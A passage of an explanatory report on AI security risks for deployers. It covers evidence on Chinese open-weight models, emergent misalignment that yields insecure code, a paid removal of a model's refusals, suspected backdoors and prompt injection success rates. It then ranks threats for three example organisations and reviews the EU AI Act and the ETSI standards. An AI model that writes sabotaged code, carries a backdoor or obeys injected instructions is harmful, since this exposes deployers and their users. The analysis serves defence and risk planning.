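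The last of the five findings is that the risks are growing, and that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Part of the evidence is research showing that Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects, as CrowdStrike found with DeepSeek-R1. That behaviour is well demonstrated, but it is less clear whether anyone intended it. The headline of FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, raises the possibility.

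CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, though it lacked the information to be sure. It suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line may have accidentally taught it to associate certain groups with bad qualities, and that this may have affected its programming. When one kind of training changes unrelated behaviour in this way, researchers call it emergent misalignment. If that explanation is right, the insecure code is not data poisoning, because nobody intended the model to write it, but a customer who runs the code still has the same security hole.

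Political restrictions are easier to attribute to the developers. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. CrowdStrike ran the raw model without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights. They are consistent with Chinese rules that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes similar restrictions in Qwen, including on Tiananmen Square. These restrictions are very probably deliberate control of content, but they are not a hidden attack on the deployer's systems.

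Other evidence in the report concerns different problems. Somebody spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of the newest open-weight model by Zhipu, another Chinese developer, from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. That makes the model easier to misuse, but the change was made to a copy after release. The chairmen also rely on an advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), about Chinese developers that trained their models on the answers of American models. Such copying doesn't imply that the resulting models contain traps.

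None of this evidence shows that a Chinese developer hid a backdoor in a model it released. The risk remains suspected, but it is reasonable to plan for because backdoors are so hard to find. At present, a deployer probably has more to fear from prompt injection, which any stranger who can send an email can attempt without the developer's help. Just Security notes that Chinese models have been unusually susceptible to it, and in the *BrowseSafe++* tests revised injections succeeded about three times as often against Moonshot's Kimi K2 as against Claude Sonnet 5.

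Both governments have a stake in how people read these findings. Industry experts in China called the inquiry politically driven, according to *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The chairmen want the United States to build competing open models. Their 12 recommendations, summarised in Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

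They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Cursor's customers could have learned from such a list that the product used Moonshot's model, but not whether the model had been tampered with. Avoiding Chinese models wouldn't rule out tampering either. War on the Rocks argues that the software supply chain for AI is extremely hard to audit wherever a model comes from, and anyone in the world can put poisoned text on a page that an American crawler collects. Hosting a Chinese model on American servers, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China, but it wouldn't stop a backdoored agent from sending the data out through its own tools.

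### Three organisations

The five premises apply very differently to a museum with a public chatbot, the furniture shop with its email agent, and a software company that fine-tunes a downloaded model. The table ranks the threats to each organisation by expected damage and by how much the organisation can do about them. The ranking is a judgement, because nobody has the loss figures needed to calculate it.

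| Organisation | First | Second | Third | What could change the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum with a public chatbot and no tools | Jailbreaking | Prompt injection | Poisoning | Connecting the chatbot to bookings or visitors' reviews |
| Furniture shop with an email agent on a rented commercial model | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | Poisoning | Fine-tuning each month on customers' chats |
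| Software company that fine-tunes a downloaded model for its programmers | Poisoning | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | Letting the model read web pages and run commands unsupervised |

The museum's chatbot answers questions about opening hours and exhibitions from text that its staff wrote. It holds no confidential information and can't take actions, so an attacker can only make it produce bad text. Most likely, a visitor would get it to say something offensive and post a screenshot. A visitor could also use direct injection to make it promise free entry, but staff at the door can refuse to honour that. Outsiders can't hide instructions in the text it uses, because staff wrote it. Injection and poisoning therefore don't matter more than jailbreaks for this museum, which should choose a model with good refusals and limit the chatbot to questions about the museum.

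Indirect injection clearly comes first for the furniture shop, because a stranger's email can reach an agent that reads private orders, sends messages and issues refunds. Jailbreaks come second because people at the chat window will certainly attempt them, although each success does the shop little harm. A backdoor in the rented model could do far more, but the shop can't inspect the weights, and the limits it needs against injection would also block many of the actions a backdoor might trigger. Poisoning therefore ranks below jailbreaking, so the claim is only half right here. Monthly training on customers' chats would change that ranking, because outsiders would then write part of the training data.

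When the software company takes the model's files, it also takes on the maker's duties. A malicious file could take over a programmer's computer before the model has answered a question, but the company can easily reduce that risk by using safe formats and opening new models on an isolated machine. It also has to consider who wrote its fine-tuning examples and whether the model adds security flaws to code, so human review is valuable even if nobody has tampered with anything. Its users are its own employees, who have little reason to jailbreak a model that the company could retrain to answer them. Of the three organisations, this is the only one for which injection and poisoning both matter more than jailbreaks, and injection would matter most if the model began to act on web pages without supervision.

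### Legal duties and standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against attacks such as data poisoning and model poisoning. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but it requires these systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who exploit a weakness to change what a system does. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email seems to fit that description, while a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot they are allowed to use fits it less well.

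The article doesn't apply to high-risk systems yet. It was due to apply to most of them on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Systems that count as high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act now have until December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those uses include human resources, credit and law enforcement, according to Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus*. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2, 2028. Verdantix warns that the delay doesn't cover every obligation in the Act.

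David C's system for sorting job applications would probably be high-risk, while the furniture shop's customer service agent probably would not. The Act calls an organisation that uses a system its "deployer", but it puts the main duties on the "provider", which can be a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. A recruitment firm that builds a CV sorter on a rented model may therefore count as a provider, and it can't assume that the model's maker will meet Article 15 for it.

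Organisations outside the high-risk categories can use ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a voluntary standard from a European standards body. It treats AI as a separate category of technology and addresses risks that include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. The earlier specification set out 13 principles, divided into 72 more detailed ones that an organisation can track, covering a system from design to the end of its life, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*.

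David C arranged his advice on prompt injection to match that earlier specification. The advice ranges from training developers to monitoring failed tool calls. The furniture shop could follow it now, although Article 15 may never apply to its agent.
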